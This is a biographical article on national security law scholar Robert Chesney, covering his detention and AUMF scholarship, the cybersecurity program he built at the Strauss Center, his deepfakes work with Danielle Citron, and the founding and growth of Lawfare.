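# Robert Chesney: national security law scholar, Lawfare co-founder and dean of Texas Law

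## Education, legal practice and academic posts before the deanship

Robert M. Chesney (born 1971), who goes by Bobby, is an American scholar of national security law and has been dean of the University of Texas School of Law in Austin since 1 July 2022. He became known for writing about whom the United States may hold without trial in fighting terrorism. He later turned to cybersecurity and deepfakes, which are realistic but false recordings or images made with machine learning. Many people outside law schools know him as a co-founder of Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security that began in 2010, or from the National Security Law Podcast, which he started in 2017 with Steve Vladeck, then a colleague at Texas.

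Chesney is a third-generation Texan from San Antonio. He earned a bachelor's degree in political science and psychology from Texas Christian University in 1994 and a law degree from Harvard in 1997, both magna cum laude, according to *Robert Chesney*, an entry in a database of American law deans. He then worked as a law clerk, helping judges research cases and draft opinions. He clerked for Lewis A. Kaplan of the federal trial court in Manhattan and Robert D. Sack of the Second Circuit, the appeals court above it, according to Texas Law's *Robert M. Chesney*. He next joined the litigation department of Davis Polk & Wardwell, a large New York firm.

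He left practice to teach at Wake Forest University School of Law in North Carolina. Chesney told Sugarman (2021), in *Hewlett's Five Questions With Bobby Chesney*, that his academic career began in 2002, which is consistent with the six years at Wake Forest reported in UT Austin News' *Robert Chesney Appointed Dean of the School of Law*. The students chose him as teacher of the year once, and the school's dean chose him in another year. In 2007 he joined the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners that drafts influential restatements of the law.

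The law he had chosen to teach was changing fast. In September 2001 al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, and within days Congress passed the Authorization for the Use of Military Force (AUMF). It lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those he finds to have planned, carried out or aided the attacks, and against whoever harbored them. The statute has no end date and does not mention prisoners. The Bush administration nonetheless claimed a power of military detention, the holding of a person as an enemy fighter under the law of war without a criminal conviction. In January 2002 it began to bring such prisoners to the naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. It argued that foreigners held there had no right to habeas corpus, the court procedure by which a prisoner makes the government justify the detention before a judge. Over several years, the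 Supreme Court rejected much of this position. In 2004, in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, it accepted that the AUMF allowed the detention of a man captured with Taliban forces in Afghanistan, but ruled that, because he was a citizen, he could contest the facts before a neutral decision-maker. On the same day, in *Rasul v. Bush*, it ruled that federal courts could hear petitions from Guantánamo prisoners. Congress tried to take away that jurisdiction, and in June 2008 the Court ruled in *Boumediene v. Bush* that the Constitution guaranteed the prisoners habeas corpus. Trial judges in Washington then had to decide, case by case and with very little guidance from Congress, whom the government could hold and on what evidence.

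That same year Chesney came to Texas as a visiting professor, and in 2009 he took a permanent post. He became associate dean for academic affairs in 2011, overseeing the curriculum and teaching, and held the job until he became dean. (The law school's page lists his time in the job as both twelve years and 2011 to 2022. The dates are right, since the university and the Strauss Center, his other base on campus, both give 2011 as the start.) He also co-chaired the university's Council for Texas Impact and, later, the planning of its ten-year strategy.

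Chesney's biographies list different named chairs, mostly because they date from different years. In January 2014 he was the Charles I. Francis Professor in Law. By January 2021 he held the James A. Baker III Chair in the Rule of Law and World Affairs. As dean he holds the John Jeffers Research Chair in Law. The Strauss Center's *Robert M. Chesney* lists only that chair, while the law school's page lists both the Jeffers and Baker chairs.

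### Government work on detention and intelligence

Chesney worked for the Justice Department during his first year on the permanent faculty. On 22 January 2009, two days after taking office, President Barack Obama ordered three reviews of how the United States treated captured terrorism suspects, which people often confuse. Chesney's group, the Detention Policy Task Force, dealt with future policy, according to the American Presidency Project's summary of the orders. Another group reviewed interrogation and the transfer of prisoners to other countries. The third reviewed the case of each man held at Guantánamo, with the aim of closing the prison within a year. The Guantanamo Review Task Force's *Final Report* (2010) is dated exactly one year after the orders.

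Executive Order 13493 (text in the White House's *Review of Detention Policy Options*) put the attorney general and the secretary of defense jointly in charge of a group that would review every lawful option for the "apprehension, detention, trial, transfer, release, or other disposition" of people captured in armed conflicts and counterterrorism operations. The secretaries of state and homeland security, the heads of national intelligence and the CIA, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff were also members, or could send someone in their place. The group was to identify the options consistent with both national security and "the interests of justice", and report to the president within 180 days.

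In July 2009, the Detention Policy Task Force had only a preliminary report ready. It covered military commissions, the military courts that try enemy fighters for war crimes, and how officials should decide where to prosecute a terrorism suspect. The co-chairs gave the group another six months, according to the Department of Justice's *Detention Policy Task Force Issues Preliminary Report*. *The Struggles of Obama’s Detention Policy Task Force* (2009), a commentary from the Brennan Center, a New York institute that campaigns on civil liberties, criticized the group for starting from the premise that some prisoners were "too dangerous to release" and then looking for legal procedures that would lead to that conclusion.

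It is hard to tell how much of this was Chesney's doing. His official biographies all say he served in the Justice Department "in connection with" the task force, but none gives him a title or credits him with any part of its reports. Under the order, only federal officers and employees could sit on the task force or work on its staff, so if he was on the staff he must have been on the government's payroll and not an outside consultant. The posting was probably short, because by 10 September 2009 he had published an opinion piece on the detention debate in the *Washington Post*, which a serving department lawyer would not normally do.

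He has also sat on two boards that advised the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American spy agencies. He was an associate member of the Intelligence Science Board and a full member of the Advanced Technology Board. His biographies do not date either appointment. Although he is a lawyer, the boards' subjects fit the early interests he described to Sugarman. He was drawn to the field by the way new technology upsets settled legal rules, and in 2002 he was thinking mainly of military hardware, surveillance and other technical means of collecting intelligence. He turned to cybersecurity because those technologies all depend on secure computers and networks, and because he had long loved computers.

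### The Strauss Center and the cybersecurity program

He acted on that interest at the Robert S. Strauss Center for International Security and Law, a research center that serves the whole university, not only the law school. It funds research on international affairs, runs fellowships and public events, and tries to bring academics together with people from government and business. It is named after Robert Strauss, a lawyer and ambassador who founded the firm Akin Gump. He gave $5 million to start it and his firm gave $2.5 million, according to Akin Gump's *University of Texas Announces Opening of Robert S. Strauss Center* (2007).

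The Strauss Center (2007) named James M. Lindsay, a foreign policy scholar, as its director in September 2007, when Chesney was still at Wake Forest. The historian Francis Gavin succeeded Lindsay and thanked him as the "first director" in *New Director Reflects on Strauss Center’s Beginnings* (Gavin, 2009). In January 2014, the Strauss Center (2014) announced that Chesney was taking over. Some biographies, including the Lieber Institute's *Prof Robert Chesney* at West Point, wrongly call him the founding director. He gave up the post on becoming dean in 2022, and Adam Klein, a former chairman of the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, succeeded him. Chesney still leads the center's work on cybersecurity and national security law, but pages that list him as director are out of date.

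The center was already active when Chesney took over. In early 2014 it had a large project on climate change and political stability in Africa, and new ones on intelligence, Mexican security and energy were on the way. Chesney added the Integrated Cybersecurity Studies program, based on the idea that the people who deal with cyberattacks do not understand one another's work: officials lack the technical basics, engineers do not know the law, and lawyers miss the business side. Few people have time to master all of it, but he thought a university could help by designing courses from scratch that a student from any of these fields could follow.

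Most of the outside money that can be traced came from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large California grant-maker. The Hewlett Foundation's *University of Texas at Austin* (2017) lists $150,000 for one year. The foundation's grant pages for 2018, 2019 and 2020 add $250,000, $450,000 and $30,000, which brings the total to $880,000 in under three years. The true figure is probably higher, because the 2017 award was already meant to "continue" the foundation's support. In return Hewlett wanted more than classes in Austin. It asked for model curricula and teaching materials that other professors could use free of charge online, and for research of use to policymakers. (Sugarman worked for Hewlett, so his interview with Chesney is a funder talking to a grantee, and he asks nothing awkward.)

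Chesney's own course, Cybersecurity Law, Policy, and Institutions, was the core of the program he founded. The center added an introduction to the technology for students with no technical background, and shorter courses on privacy law, breach response and the international law of cyber operations. Graduate students from any department can become fellows. To earn the center's certificate, a fellow must pass at least four courses from an approved list, including at least one from the technical track and one from the non-technical track, with a grade of 3.0 or better in any that are graded. The Strauss Center's *Cybersecurity Student Fellows* sets out these rules, and its course list for 2024–2025 lists someone else as teaching the core course and includes newer seminars on cryptocurrency and propaganda. In 2020 the law school built a cybersecurity specialization on the same courses within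 its LL.M., a one-year master's degree for people who already have a law degree, according to LLM Guide's *University of Texas School of Law Launches New LLM Concentration in Cybersecurity* (2020).

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, runs a competition called Cyber 9/12 in which teams of four students advise on a fictional cyber crisis. Each team gets a packet of realistic documents, submits written recommendations, and then answers judges' questions in person. Teams that advance do this again after the crisis gets worse. Chesney's center used to send teams to Washington, then arranged to host a regional round in Austin so that more students could take part. That round is still running. The Strauss Center's *Technology & National Security* lists fall 2026 as the opening of applications for 2027.

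The most widely circulated part of the program is Chesney's textbook, *Cybersecurity Law, Policy, and Institutions*, which he calls an eCasebook. He posted version 3.0 in March 2020. The free, 137-page book supported a full three-credit course and assumed almost no prior knowledge of law, policy or computing. Chesney told Sugarman that the hard part was finding an order for topics as far apart as insurance coverage, false advertising and military cyber operations against the Islamic State.

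His solution was to start from two interests that every society has: minimizing hostile hacking and enabling some of its own institutions to hack. Most of the book is about the first, covering how to penalize attackers, get companies and agencies to defend themselves better, and organize for a serious incident. The rest covers lawful hacking by the police, the intelligence agencies and the military. A reader trained only in data-breach law would learn why a government that punishes intrusions also carries them out, and under what authority.

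Chesney counted more than 5,000 downloads of the book by January 2021, and the university counted nearly 10,000 by the spring of 2022, a good showing for a free text in a young field. The university also said that teachers across the country had adopted the book, but did not name their schools. There is less evidence about how the students fared. When Sugarman asked where they ended up, Chesney said it was too soon to judge the effect on careers and offered one anecdote, about a policy student who had helped with cybersecurity diplomacy during a summer at an American embassy.

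### The CISA advisory committee

On 1 December 2021, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that Chesney would be one of the first 23 members of its outside advisory committee (CISA, 2021). CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security and helps protect civilian government networks and services such as power and water. The defense act for fiscal year 2021 had required the department to create the committee. Chesney was the only law professor on it. Most of the other members ran companies or their security departments, and the rest included the mayor of Austin and the president of the hacker conference DEF CON.

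The committee could only make recommendations. Its first assignments included the shortage of cybersecurity workers, basic security habits, and false information that could endanger critical infrastructure. CISA's *CSAC Kickoff Meeting Summary* (2025) records one remark by Chesney at the opening meeting. George Stathakopoulos, Apple's head of corporate security, had said that many small suppliers could not afford decent security and needed a step-by-step guide. Chesney added that tax breaks for companies that improved their practices would help, though only Congress could have enacted them. He makes similar points about incentives in his book.

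He did not stay on the committee long. CISA (2022) listed him in May 2022, but he is not among the 34 names in CISA (2023) a year later. Neither list gives a reason, but he became dean in between, which may well be why he left. The committee made 135 recommendations in 2023, up from 53 in 2022, according to CISA (2024).

The CISA committee lost all its members on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, when the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, ended every membership on the department's advisory committees. Chesney had left at least twenty months earlier. On 29 January, Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), wrote to the new secretary, Kristi Noem, asking her to reinstate the members or appoint qualified replacements quickly. His letter listed the CISA committee among the bodies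 that Congress had created, and dismissing its members did not repeal the statute behind it. However, the charter that CISA (2023) had filed with Congress on 23 May 2023 was good for two years and would expire in May 2025 unless renewed.

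## His arguments on detention, military force, cyber operations and deepfakes

Most of Chesney's articles deal with new kinds of enemies or technologies that do not fit the categories in existing statutes. Judges and government lawyers improvise because Congress has not acted. He usually wants Congress to pass a more specific law, often with an expiration date.

### Courts and detention

After *Boumediene*, a judge hearing a Guantánamo case might have to decide whether a man had trained at an al-Qaeda camp, while the government insisted that its own experts were better able to judge. In *National Security Fact Deference* (2009), Chesney asked when judges should defer to the government on such factual questions. He found that judges often deferred but rarely gave a coherent reason.

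He treated deference as a "decision rule", a rule for settling a question that a court cannot answer with certainty. The main issue was then which institution is more likely to get the fact right. The executive may have better information, more expertise or both. Chesney wanted judges to consider the two separately and to make the government show that it had used its advantage reliably. Employing Yemen analysts, for example, would not justify deference if none of them had looked at the file. He also thought secrecy was a poor reason to defer, because courts have other ways to protect secrets. But he let judges weigh democratic accountability and the risk to their own standing, which could still favor the government in some cases. Robert Turner, who ran a national security law institute at the University of Virginia and had Chesney as a student there in 2004, wrote a friendly reply, *The Constitutional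 Foundation for Fact Deference in National Security Cases* (2009), that based deference on the Constitution.

Two years later Chesney turned from the facts to the legal standard. By then American forces had held more than 100,000 people without charge in Iraq alone, and about 779 at Guantánamo between 2002 and 2008. In *Who May Be Held*, Chesney (2011) reviewed how judges had ruled on whom the government could detain. They agreed that it could hold some people without charge, and most agreed that this included members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban. They disagreed about what made someone a member of a secret organization with no uniforms or payroll, whether the government could hold a person who helped the group without joining it, and even which law applied. In January 2010 a divided appeals panel declared in *al-Bihani v. Obama* that only American law mattered, not the international laws of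 war. A majority of that court's active judges later said the declaration had been unnecessary to the decision and was therefore not binding.

Chesney admitted that most of the Guantánamo cases depended on the strength of the evidence rather than on these legal boundaries. He thought the boundaries still mattered because military lawyers would apply the judges' words elsewhere, including to prisoners in Afghanistan and to decisions about whom to kill. Tighter detention rules could also backfire, because if holding a suspect becomes too hard, officials may choose a drone strike or have another government detain him.

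Chesney wanted Congress to write the standard for detention. Under his outline, membership would be enough, and knowingly attending a training camp would be strong but not conclusive evidence of membership. The government would also have to show that the person meant to take an active part in the group. Congress would have to say plainly whether support without membership was also grounds for detention, and whether the power to detain had geographic limits.

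Two advocacy groups, Human Rights First and the Constitution Project, had argued in a report from former federal judges that the courts were coping well. Chesney replied that nobody doubted judges could develop rules case by case. He saw the question as who should decide whom the country is at war with, and he thought elected legislators had the better claim. He was less sure about the practical result, warning that Congress would not stop at defining the enemy and that someone who agreed with him in principle might reasonably prefer no bill at all.

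The defense act that Congress passed in December 2011 showed that he was right to worry. It confirmed the power to hold members and substantial supporters of al-Qaeda, the Taliban and "associated forces", but did not define membership or associated forces. It also added new limits on moving prisoners out of Guantánamo.

### The CIA, the military and cyber operations

After Navy SEALs killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, told a television interviewer that the raid had been a "title 50" operation under his command. Title 50 of the US Code contains the CIA's legal authorities, while Title 10 covers the armed forces. In *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate*, Chesney (2012) took the raid as the latest sign that military and intelligence operations were merging. The CIA had begun carrying out killings, and special operations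 units had expanded their own intelligence work.

Oversight still depended on whether an operation counted as a CIA covert action or a secret military operation. A CIA covert action needed the president's approval and notice to the congressional intelligence committees. A secret military operation connected to an ongoing war needed neither, even in a country far from the fighting. Two nearly identical raids could therefore get very different scrutiny. Chesney proposed requiring approval from the president or the secretary of defense for any unacknowledged military operation outside a combat zone, and notice to the armed services committees. In the most sensitive cases, only a few congressional leaders and the committees' senior lawyers would be told, since the lawyers might notice a legal problem that the politicians had missed. He also wanted Congress to state that the CIA must obey the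 law of war wherever that law applies. He did not want Congress to make the same commitment about respecting other countries' sovereignty, because the international law on spying and covert action was too unsettled.

Wall (2011), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, thought the problem lay in Congress. He argued that Titles 10 and 50 of the U.S. Code support each other, and that an operation under military command is a military operation even if the intelligence committees label it differently. He wanted Congress to modernize its committee structure. That would simplify reporting, but it would not address Chesney's point about who in the executive branch must approve a secret raid.

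Cyber operations were the hardest to classify, since the same intrusion can be used for spying and then for an attack, and can pass through servers in several countries. Chesney asked Congress to confirm the military's authority to attack computer networks in defense or under an authorization of force, and to require prompt notice of operations with serious effects outside a war zone. Congress did much of this. A 2017 law required notice to the armed services committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. A 2018 law classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which exempted them from the covert action rules. It also authorized responses to sustained cyber campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. Chesney's 2020 paper, *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations*, covers this body of law. He followed it with a comparison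 of American and British cyber institutions, according to a CV posted by the University of Texas School of Law.

### The settlement that would not last

In *Beyond the Battlefield, Beyond Al Qaeda*, Chesney (2013) argued that the stability detention law seemed to have reached by about 2011 was an illusion. The courts had upheld the basic power to detain, and Congress had put it in a statute. President Obama had dropped the label "enemy combatant" and stopped citing his constitutional powers as a basis for detention, but he claimed essentially the same authority as George W. Bush had in his last years in office. This stability depended on an undisputed war in Afghanistan and a fairly identifiable enemy, and both were disappearing. American troops were leaving, and al-Qaeda was breaking up into regional groups with uncertain ties to its old leaders.

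His main example was Ahmed Warsame, a member of the Somali group al-Shabaab who had been building ties with al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch. In April 2011 American commandos seized him from a small boat between Yemen and Somalia. He was not a member of al-Qaeda and had never been near the Afghan battlefields. Interrogators questioned him aboard a Navy ship for two months, and then the administration flew him to New York to face criminal charges, so the government did not have to prove in court that the AUMF covered him. Chesney expected more such cases and called new rulings on who the enemy was a "virtual certainty."

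The rulings came, but they changed less than Chesney expected. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Moath al-Alwi, a Yemeni held since 2002, who argued that the war had changed so much that the power to hold him had lapsed. The Supreme Court declined to take the case. But in 2021 a trial judge ordered the release of Asadullah Haroon Gul, an Afghan whose militia had made peace with the Afghan government. Chesney had also raised the possibility, which he called speculative, that judges would one day review drone strikes. In 2014 a judge agreed that courts could consider a suit over the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American in Yemen, but dismissed the suit because the law gave his family no remedy.

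### The proposal to replace the AUMF

In February 2013 the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, published *A Statutory Framework for Next-Generation Terrorist Threats*, a plan for a new statute. Chesney wrote it with his Lawfare co-founders, Jack Goldsmith of Harvard and Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution, and with Matthew Waxman, a Columbia professor who had worked at the State and Defense Departments. They argued that the AUMF was becoming outdated because it was aimed at the people behind the September 11 attacks, and the government could apply it to newer groups only through an ever longer chain of associations.

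They did not think police work would always fill the gap, because in parts of Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan nobody could make an arrest. The president could act alone as commander in chief under Article II of the Constitution, but they thought Congress could then disown the operation later, and the president would have a much weaker claim to hold prisoners for long. That would make it legally safer to kill a suspect than to capture him, and the government would lose any intelligence he might provide.

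The authors considered three kinds of statute:

| Approach | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize whatever force the president could already use in self-defense | Puts Congress behind the president | Does not say who the enemy is |
| Name particular groups or countries | Keeps Congress involved in each expansion | Congress may be too slow |
| Set general criteria and let the executive list groups | Flexible, with a public procedure | Could look like permanent war |

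They chose the listing system. It would borrow from the State Department's process for designating foreign terrorist organizations, but listing would expose a group to military force, not just legal penalties. The criteria might require an imminent threat to the United States. The president would have to consult, notify Congress and explain the intelligence behind each listing, and inspectors general would audit the process. Each listing, and the statute itself, would lapse after about two years unless renewed.

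Chesney and his colleagues acknowledged that, without access to classified information, they could only assume the AUMF did not cover some threats. They did not ask Congress to act at once, and they called their proposal the "least bad option".

Steve Vladeck, then teaching at American University, and Jennifer Daskal, who soon joined the faculty there, answered within weeks. Vladeck and Daskal (2013), in *After the AUMF*, argued that the plan addressed a problem that did not exist. In the latest public intelligence assessment, only al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch had both the intent and the ability to attack the American homeland, and the AUMF already covered it. Civilian courts had convicted hundreds of terrorism defendants. The president could use force against an imminent attack without prior approval. If another enemy on the scale of al-Qaeda appeared, Congress could pass a new authorization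 specific to that threat, as it had after September 11.

They also found a tension in the plan. If the new statute allowed only what the law of self-defense allows, the president already had that power, and the one important addition would be detention without trial. If it allowed more, it would permit war against groups that were not yet imminent threats. Waxman had said the authors meant the narrow version, which left them open to the charge that this was mainly a detention bill. The authors' concern that killing was easier than capture partly answers that charge, but it does not show that the country needed to detain anyone new.

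Vladeck and Daskal also distrusted the expiry dates, because Congress had renewed surveillance powers without seriously revising them and no politician would want to take a terrorist group off the list. Daskal and Vladeck (2014) expanded the reply into a full article, *After the AUMF*. They put the burden of proof on anyone seeking new war powers and stressed that Congress in 2001 had refused Bush's request for authority against all future terrorism.

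Goldsmith (2013), in *Response to Jennifer and Steve on Statutory Authority and Next-Generation Threats*, rejected the accusation that the four wanted to militarize counterterrorism. Daskal and Vladeck agreed with the four that the government should not stretch the AUMF to cover "associates of associates" of al-Qaeda. Goldsmith said the real disagreement was whether "peacetime" authorities were enough. He thought the government's conduct showed that they were not, and pointed to growing budgets for drones and special operations and a new base in Niger. Vladeck and Daskal (2013), in *A Question for Ben*, quoted Wittes's argument that any president would feel obliged to stay on the offensive and that Congress would go along. That may be a good prediction, but it is not evidence that the policy is necessary. Nor is the spending Goldsmith cited, because a government can spend heavily on drones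 without having exhausted the alternatives.

Chesney's own article, published in November 2013, falls somewhere between the two camps. The joint paper had drawn on a draft of it, but the published version raised the possibility that Congress should simply name each new enemy. He reasoned that the president could use Article II powers in an emergency if Congress was slow, and that Congress would have plenty of time to legislate for long-term detention. Vladeck and Daskal had argued much the same. Chesney also went further than the joint paper in a way civil libertarians might welcome, by suggesting that habeas corpus be extended to prisoners held under the new law anywhere in the world, except those captured and held in Afghanistan before the withdrawal.

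Congress enacted neither version. In 2014 the Obama administration decided that the AUMF covered Islamic State, which had grown out of al-Qaeda in Iraq but had since broken with al-Qaeda. Bradley and Goldsmith (2017), in *Obama's AUMF Legacy*, treated that extension as a central part of what Obama left his successors. In 2015 Obama asked Congress for a separate three-year authorization, but it never voted on one. American troops left Afghanistan in 2021. In December 2025 Congress repealed the 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war with Iraq but not the 2001 statute, which was still in force going into 2026. Chesney and his co-authors correctly predicted that presidents would strain the old text, but it has lasted longer than they expected.

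Later events also posed a problem for the critics. In September 2025 the Trump administration began killing people on boats that it said were carrying drugs. It told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and relied on the president's constitutional powers, not the AUMF. When two men survived a strike that October, the administration sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador instead of detaining them. Vladeck and Daskal had counted on self-defense as a narrow backstop, but a president who defines the threat himself can make it very broad. The episode also fits the warning from Chesney's group that acting under Article II alone makes killing easier than detention. But the group's listing system probably would not have helped much, since it too would have let the president choose the enemy.

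### Deepfakes and the liar's dividend

Chesney wrote his most influential work on technology, *Deep Fakes* (2019), with Danielle Citron, a privacy scholar. The article appeared in the *California Law Review* when making a convincing fake still took some skill. They worried about a method that trains two neural networks against each other. One produces images and the other tries to spot the fakes, until the detector can no longer tell the difference. Chesney and Citron correctly expected the tools to spread quickly.

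They began with harm to individuals. People could put a woman's face into a pornographic video, blackmail her with it, or ruin someone's career with a fake confession. Deepfakes could also harm the public. One released the night before an election might sway voters before anyone could debunk it, and a fake video of soldiers killing civilians could start a riot or derail a negotiation.

The liar's dividend is the opposite problem. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a person caught on a real recording can say it is fake. Chesney and Citron pointed out that teaching the public about deepfakes makes this excuse more believable.

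A lawsuit against Tesla shows how it can work. The family of Walter Huang, an engineer who died in 2018 while using the company's Autopilot system, wanted to question Elon Musk about a 2016 video in which he made a claim on stage about how safely Tesla's cars could drive themselves. Tesla's lawyers said that Musk could not remember the details and that famous people like him were often the targets of deepfakes. They could raise this doubt without showing that anyone had made a fake, and the family would then have to spend time and money removing it. In 2023 the judge rejected this argument because it would let any famous person disown their public statements, and she tentatively ordered Musk to testify. Huang's family had a recording of a public event with an audience, which put them in a much stronger position than someone with only one phone video of a private conversation would be.

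Chesney and Citron found no remedy for deepfakes that they fully trusted. They opposed a general ban because the technology has good uses in art and education and because the First Amendment protects much false speech. Victims can already sue for defamation or intentional infliction of emotional distress, but they first have to find the culprit, who may be anonymous or abroad. A lawsuit also draws more attention to the video.

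Suing the platforms is easier in practice, but Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, bars most such suits. Chesney and Citron wanted to limit that protection to platforms that take reasonable steps against illegal content. They acknowledged that nobody knew what "reasonable" would mean, and that companies might delete lawful material out of caution. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, is narrower. It gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-made ones.

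Technical fixes had problems too. Cameras could attach proof of origin to a recording, but this would help only if phone makers and platforms widely adopted it. Another possibility in the article was the "immutable life log", a tamper-proof record of a person's movements and conversations that could serve as an alibi against a fake. Chesney and Citron expected a market for these logs among politicians and celebrities, and were uneasy about it. People who had done nothing wrong would have to accept constant surveillance to protect themselves against fakes, and employers might start to require it.

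For several years, the liar's dividend was a plausible theory supported by a few anecdotes. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), published in the *American Political Science Review*. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, they described real political scandals and varied whether the politician called the story fake, apologized or said nothing. Calling the story fake won back support, even among people from the other party, and did better than apologizing or staying silent. It worked against written reports but largely failed when participants saw video. It did not lower participants' general trust in the media.

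This result is a problem for the theory, since Chesney and Citron were most worried about people dismissing audio and video. It may not last, because the experiments took place before most people had seen convincing AI video, and calling a real video fake should become a more believable excuse as such video becomes common. Two survey experiments by John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) give some reason to expect this. Warnings about deepfakes did not help people pick out the fakes, but made them more likely to call any political video fake, including real ones. Chesney and Citron had predicted that public education would have this side effect.

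In a newer study in the *Journal of Politics*, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger (2025) tested 5,750 Americans and found that deepfake videos were no more convincing than the same false story told in text or audio. When they asked people to sort real videos from fakes, party loyalty had a large effect on accuracy only for the real videos. A politician who calls a genuine recording fake may therefore give his supporters an excuse to believe what they already wanted to.

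On the other hand, falsely calling a real video a deepfake will probably not undo all the damage from it. In experiments published in 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing and warned them that it was fake. The video still influenced many of those who believed the warning.

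## Lawfare and the National Security Law Podcast

Chesney overcame his doubts about blogging partly because law review articles were too slow for the arguments he wanted to join. He told Harvard Law School, his alma mater, that the issues were moving so quickly that "the opportunity to influence the debate was often missed." Lawfare went online on 1 September 2010.

The three founders had different backgrounds. Goldsmith had served in 2003 and 2004 under President Bush as head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the executive branch what the law allows. Wittes was a journalist without a law degree who had written editorials for the *Washington Post*. Chesney had researched detention and recently worked for Obama's task force. They started the site with little planning and, as Wittes, Chesney and Goldsmith (2011) admitted a year later in *Happy Birthday Lawfare*,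 "on a bit of a lark." Goldsmith had hesitated because he thought blogging was less rigorous than the scholarship he valued.

In the first post, *Welcome to Lawfare*, Wittes (2010) promised commentary on where efforts to protect the country run into its laws and courts. His subjects included Guantánamo habeas cases, targeted killing, cybersecurity, biosecurity and the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep sensitive evidence out of a lawsuit. He meant the name to refer both to the use of law as a weapon, which is what "lawfare" usually means, and to an America "at war with itself over the law governing its warfare with others." Chesney publicized the blog in a notice titled *Wittes, Goldsmith, and Chesney blogging on national security law and related topics*. It appeared under the heading "forthcoming scholarship", but he conceded that it was really "shameless self-promotion."

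### First readers and Chesney's early posts

The site had 368,000 visits from 191 countries in its first year. The founders cared more about who was reading, and the readers they listed included judges, congressional staff, journalists, soldiers deployed abroad and lawyers on all sides of the detention cases. Chesney later told Texas Law that the site had caught on especially with career lawyers in the military, the intelligence agencies and law enforcement. Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, called the readership "pretty small but pretty darn influential."

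Some of these readers also wrote for the site. In November 2010 Mark Martins, an Army brigadier general, sent a series of posts from Afghanistan about the military's efforts to build a legal system there. He typed most of them on a BlackBerry between appointments. David Remes, who represented Guantánamo prisoners, praised the site as a place where opponents could argue without "shooting at one another." His praise means more than Rosenzweig's because he was suing the government over policies the founders largely defended.

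Chesney's early posts in Lawfare's archive mix news with notes for other scholars. In February 2011 he summarized an essay by the law professor Eric Posner, who thought people exaggerated the danger of enemies using law as a weapon. In March he invited papers for a workshop at the Army's law school that combined academic discussion with training in the law of war. In May he and Wittes both posted a statement by Harold Koh, the State Department's top lawyer, on the killing of bin Laden. Chesney posted it fifteen minutes before Wittes, who apologized to readers for the duplication.

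Lawfare was less open to readers the founders did not know. It had no comment section, and in 2013 a contributor to the international law blog Opinio Juris complained that he had long commented regularly on its Facebook page without getting a reply. But the founders were delighted by how quickly and carefully their readers responded. Both accounts can be true if most of the conversation took place by email among people who already worked in the field.

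### From blog to institution

By May 2011 the founders had added a book review editor, Kenneth Anderson, and a Duke law professor, Curtis Bradley, along with younger staff to keep the site running. In 2013 they started a joint project with The New Republic, announced in the magazine's *Welcome to Security States*, that emphasized cybersecurity and surveillance. Edward Snowden's leak of documents about the National Security Agency (NSA) that year gave Lawfare its first big subject that was largely separate from September 11. The Lawfare Institute, a nonprofit that publishes the site in cooperation with Brookings, followed in 2014.

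Lawfare's audience grew much larger after Donald Trump took office. In February 2017 a federal appeals court refused to reinstate his ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. The next morning Trump tweeted a line from a Lawfare post by Wittes that criticized the court's reasoning. Wittes supported the ruling, but Trump seems to have read the post as supporting his side. The tweet received more than 100,000 retweets and likes, and Texas Law considered it the most important single cause of the site's wider fame.

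By late May 2017, Lawfare was on pace for nearly 10 million unique visitors that year, about 27 times the number of visits in its first year. The growth in visitors would be even greater, because one person can make many visits. But the projection was based on a few months of extraordinary news, so it is not a reliable measure of the site's normal readership. The masthead had more than 60 names by then.

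In *The Situation*, Wittes (2025) was somewhat surprised by what Lawfare had become by its fifteenth birthday. He had expected a blog for three friends with the same technical obsessions, but it now had a team of court reporters, a fellow in Kyiv, a daily podcast and a Monday editorial meeting of more than 20 people. Its writers also made more effort than in the early years to explain things to people outside the field. Lawfare (2025) counted more than 1,000 articles, podcasts, videos, papers and documents published that year.

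The institute is still small. In 2024 it had 17 employees, revenue of about $1.85 million and a loss of about $223,000, according to its tax filing, as reproduced by the nonprofit data site Siviq. Podcasts brought in roughly $558,000, or 30 percent of revenue, and donations and grants made up nearly all the rest. The institute also paid about $318,000 in fees for writing, which helps explain how it publishes so much with so few employees.

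In that filing, Chesney was the institute's treasurer and one of four board members. The others were Wittes as president, Goldsmith as secretary, and David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division. Chesney took no pay. The form lists his average work week as 10 hours, which is probably an estimate because it is a round number and the same as Goldsmith's. He does not seem to edit regularly. In July 2026, Lawfare's *Masthead* listed him as a founding editor but did not include him in its separate list of working staff.

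### The dispute over its politics

Lawfare calls its analysis non-partisan. Critics have placed it on the right and on the left at different times, and the founders accept that both reputations had some basis.

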